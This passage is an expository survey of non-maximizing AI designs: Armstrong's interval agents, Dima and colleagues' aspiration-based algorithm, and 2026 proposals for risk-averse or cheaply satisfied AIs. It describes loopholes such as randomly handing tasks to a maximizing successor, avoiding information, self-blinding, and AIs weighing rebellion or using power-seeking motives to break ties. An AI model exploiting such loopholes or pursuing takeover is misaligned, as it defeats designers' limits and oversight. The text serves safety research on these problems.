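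One of Armstrong's cases shows how much the tie-breaker can matter. Utility lies between 0 and 1, and the interval is a tiny band around ½. The agent will see two numbers, x and y, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and then choose one as its utility. Choosing at random gives an expected utility of ½, so this policy passes.

The agent could also become a maximizer of a different function, which equals 1 if the utility falls inside the band and 0 otherwise. Because the band is tiny, both numbers usually fall outside it and tie at 0, so the successor's tie-breaking rule determines almost every choice. The successor is acceptable if it breaks ties at random, which gives an expected utility of ½, but fails if it takes the higher number, which gives about ⅔.

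Taking the lower number would give about ⅓. But ⅓ and ⅔ average to ½, so the agent could flip a coin between a successor that always takes the higher number and one that always takes the lower. In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Armstrong admits that the design fails because it doesn't rule out a random mix of an extreme, optimized policy and an inefficient one.

The workshop agent can exploit the same gap if it may randomize between plans. Suppose it carries out plan E, which makes 90 units, but switches to plan C with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The average output is 100 units and the average cost is 2.1, compared with 5 for plan D. If ties go to the lowest average cost, the agent chooses this mix. It misses the target almost every time and very rarely builds a million units. An ordinary threshold on expected output also permits this mix, because the average is at least 100.

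A commenter suggested that the designer could also set a range for the variance. The standard deviation of output in this mix is about 3,200 units, so even a loose limit on variance would exclude the mix. The designer would still need a rule for choosing among the policies that satisfy both limits.

### Other ways the interval agent can change

The interval stops the agent from becoming a U-maximizer, but it doesn't stop the agent from changing in other ways. Armstrong describes an agent that has three actions, worth 0, 4 and 11, and needs an expected utility strictly between 4 and 6. Someone will remove one action at random, and the agent will choose between the other two.

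If the agent waits and the pair left is 0 and 4, nothing it can do is acceptable, so it has a reason to commit itself beforehand. Of the eight ways to settle the three possible pairs without randomizing, only two pass. One takes 0 over 4, 4 over 11, and 11 over 0, for an average of (0 + 4 + 11) / 3 = 5. The other reverses all three choices and also averages 5. Both form a cycle, so no single ranking of the actions could produce either one. Choosing at random also passes. A reply under the post calls the design "highly unstable" and predicts that the agent will usually turn itself into something else very quickly.

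The agent may also avoid information. In the same discussion's example, someone wants to keep their confidence in a claim between 0.4 and 0.6, but a video exists that would settle the matter. If their confidence is already in that range, they should not watch it. If it is 0.3, they can't slant the evidence to raise their confidence on average, but they could ask an unreliable person to watch the video and describe it vaguely. That might give them, say, a 20% chance of reaching the range.

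Trying to make a satisficer stay satisfied creates a similar problem. In the discussion of Armstrong's 2011 post, someone considers requiring that expected utility never fall below the threshold after reaching it. The agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off at that point, since no new evidence could then lower its expectation.

### Agents that aim at a target

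*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for agents that pursue targets instead of maximizing. The user specifies an aspiration, a set of acceptable values for the expected totals of one or more measurements. For example, the user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. The agent never combines the measurements into a single score.

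The algorithm assumes that the agent knows how likely each action is to lead to each state and that no state can occur twice in a task. With one measurement and an exact target, it works as follows.

1. The agent works backwards from the end of the task. For every state and action, it calculates the lowest and highest expected total it could still reach.
2. It picks a candidate action by any method the designer likes.
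3. If the target lies within the candidate's range, the agent takes that action. If the target lies outside, the agent aims for the nearest value the candidate can reach and finds a second action that lies on the other side of the target. It then randomizes between the two so that the average equals the target, giving the candidate as much probability as possible.
4. After acting, it sees which state it has reached and sets a new target there. If the old target was a third of the way up the action's range, the new one is a third of the way up the new state's range.
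5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the task ends.

For example, an agent in a workshop might have to make an expected 100 units in a day using one of two machines. The new machine works on half of all days.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Morning output | 40 | 100 if it works, 0 if it fails |
| Possible afternoon output | 20 to 80 | 0 to 200 if it works, 0 to 60 if it fails |
| Range of the expected total | 60 to 120 | 50 to 180 |

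A maximizer would use the new machine and expect 180 units. The aspiration-based agent may use either machine. With the old machine, 100 is two thirds of the way up the range, so the agent makes 60 units in the afternoon and ends the day with exactly 100. With the new machine, 100 is about 38% of the way up the range, and the agent ends the day with about 177 units if the machine works and 23 if it fails, for an average of 100.

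Now suppose the target is 55 and the agent can also stay closed all day. If it picks the old machine as its candidate, even the machine's lowest possible output is too high. The agent can reach the target on average by using the old machine with probability 11/12, aiming for 60 units, and staying closed otherwise.

The method works because the targets in the possible next states, added to what the agent has already gained, always average to the previous target. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets any feasible aspiration in expectation if its model of the world is right. When there are several measurements, the algorithm replaces the lowest and highest totals with the totals of reference policies, using one more policy than there are measurements. With two measurements, the three policies' totals form the corners of a triangle, and the agent keeps its targets inside it.

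The calculation before a task grows in proportion to the number of combinations of state, action and next state. The work at each step of the task grows in proportion to the number of actions and doesn't depend on the number of states. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long it takes to find the reference policies. In experiments on random environments, the average number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of measurements.

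### What breaks ties among policies that hit the target

Both machines meet the target of 100 units, so which one the agent uses depends on the candidate action in step 2. Dima and colleagues let the designer choose that candidate by an arbitrary procedure. Step 3 then gives the candidate as much probability as possible, so the tie-breaker has as much influence as the target allows.

They suggest several criteria for the choice. An agent that prefers low variance would choose the old machine. The agent could also avoid side effects, stay close to a default policy learned from people, or look for actions that improve its knowledge. A more unusual criterion, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world from a given state if it tried, or if it malfunctioned. A state in which the agent controls a powerful successor should have high disordering potential, which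 would count against it.

The paper warns against fully minimizing any of these criteria, for the usual reason that optimization can have unintended consequences. It recommends the same kind of weighted draw as soft best-of-n, with the probability of an action proportional to

exp(−β × loss),

where the loss combines the chosen criteria and β is the inverse of the temperature. If the old machine has a loss of 1 and the new one a loss of 2, the agent picks the old machine 73% of the time with β = 1 and 99.995% of the time with β = 10. A designer therefore has to limit β as well as the target, or the agent will exploit any flaw in the loss. The paper discusses these criteria in theory and doesn't report tests of whether they make agents safer.

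A user can also ask for at least 100 units with no upper limit, and the agent then starts out as a satisficer. In later states, its range of acceptable totals may shrink until the top of the range is below the highest total it could reach. The agent then avoids maximizing in some situations where an ordinary satisficer could still maximize.

The guarantee doesn't directly cover successors. Handing the whole task to a maximizer would normally overshoot the target, but handing it over with a small probability and otherwise doing nothing could hit the target on average. A successor that never affects the measured totals could do anything. A designer can limit this by adding a second measurement, since the algorithm accepts aspirations such as "the probability of this event is at most 0.001". If the event is the creation of another agent, the limit holds for every tie-breaker. But the agent's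 model has to be able to identify the event, so the designer still faces the difficulty of defining what counts as a successor.

### Risk-averse and cheaply satisfied AIs

Two proposals from 2026 try to make AIs content with little without relying on a threshold. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill suggest training AIs so that each additional dollar matters less to them. Their example is

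u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning the AI almost unlimited resources and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Its expected utility is then about 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it prefer cooperation. But if it gives the rebellion a 52% chance, no payment is large enough, because the promise can never be worth more than 0.51. Forethought accepts that the approach fails for AIs that are nearly certain they could succeed.

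Unlike f, this utility keeps rising with wealth, so two different amounts never tie and the AI needs no tie-breaker. It already maximizes expected utility, and Forethought argues that this makes its preferences stable, since they satisfy the standard axioms, including the independence axiom, which a threshold on expected utility violates. When a reader mentioned quantilizers, Forethought replied that compatibility with expected utility is one way such preferences differ from a quantilizer's, and that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

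Early evidence suggests that developers can influence AIs' attitudes to risk. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trained models with 9 to 31 billion parameters to have a risk-averse character, and the trait carried over to situations unlike those in training. The paper leaves open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for anyone to buy the models' cooperation. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured existing models' attitudes to risk. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had a risk premium of about 5% at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% at $10 million, while two smaller open-weight models were close to risk-neutral at all stakes. By comparison, Forethought's example AI would give up more than 99.99% of the expected value of a coin flip for $10 million to avoid the risk.

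The other proposal starts from preferences that an AI has acquired by accident and that take little to satisfy, such as wanting a high score from a grader. Developers would satisfy these preferences as long as they didn't catch the AI undermining their control. This resembles a threshold more closely, because a satisfied preference no longer distinguishes between the AI's options, so the AI chooses based on whatever else it wants. An AI that also wants to help may then do better work, but one whose remaining motive is to gain power will use that motive to break ties.
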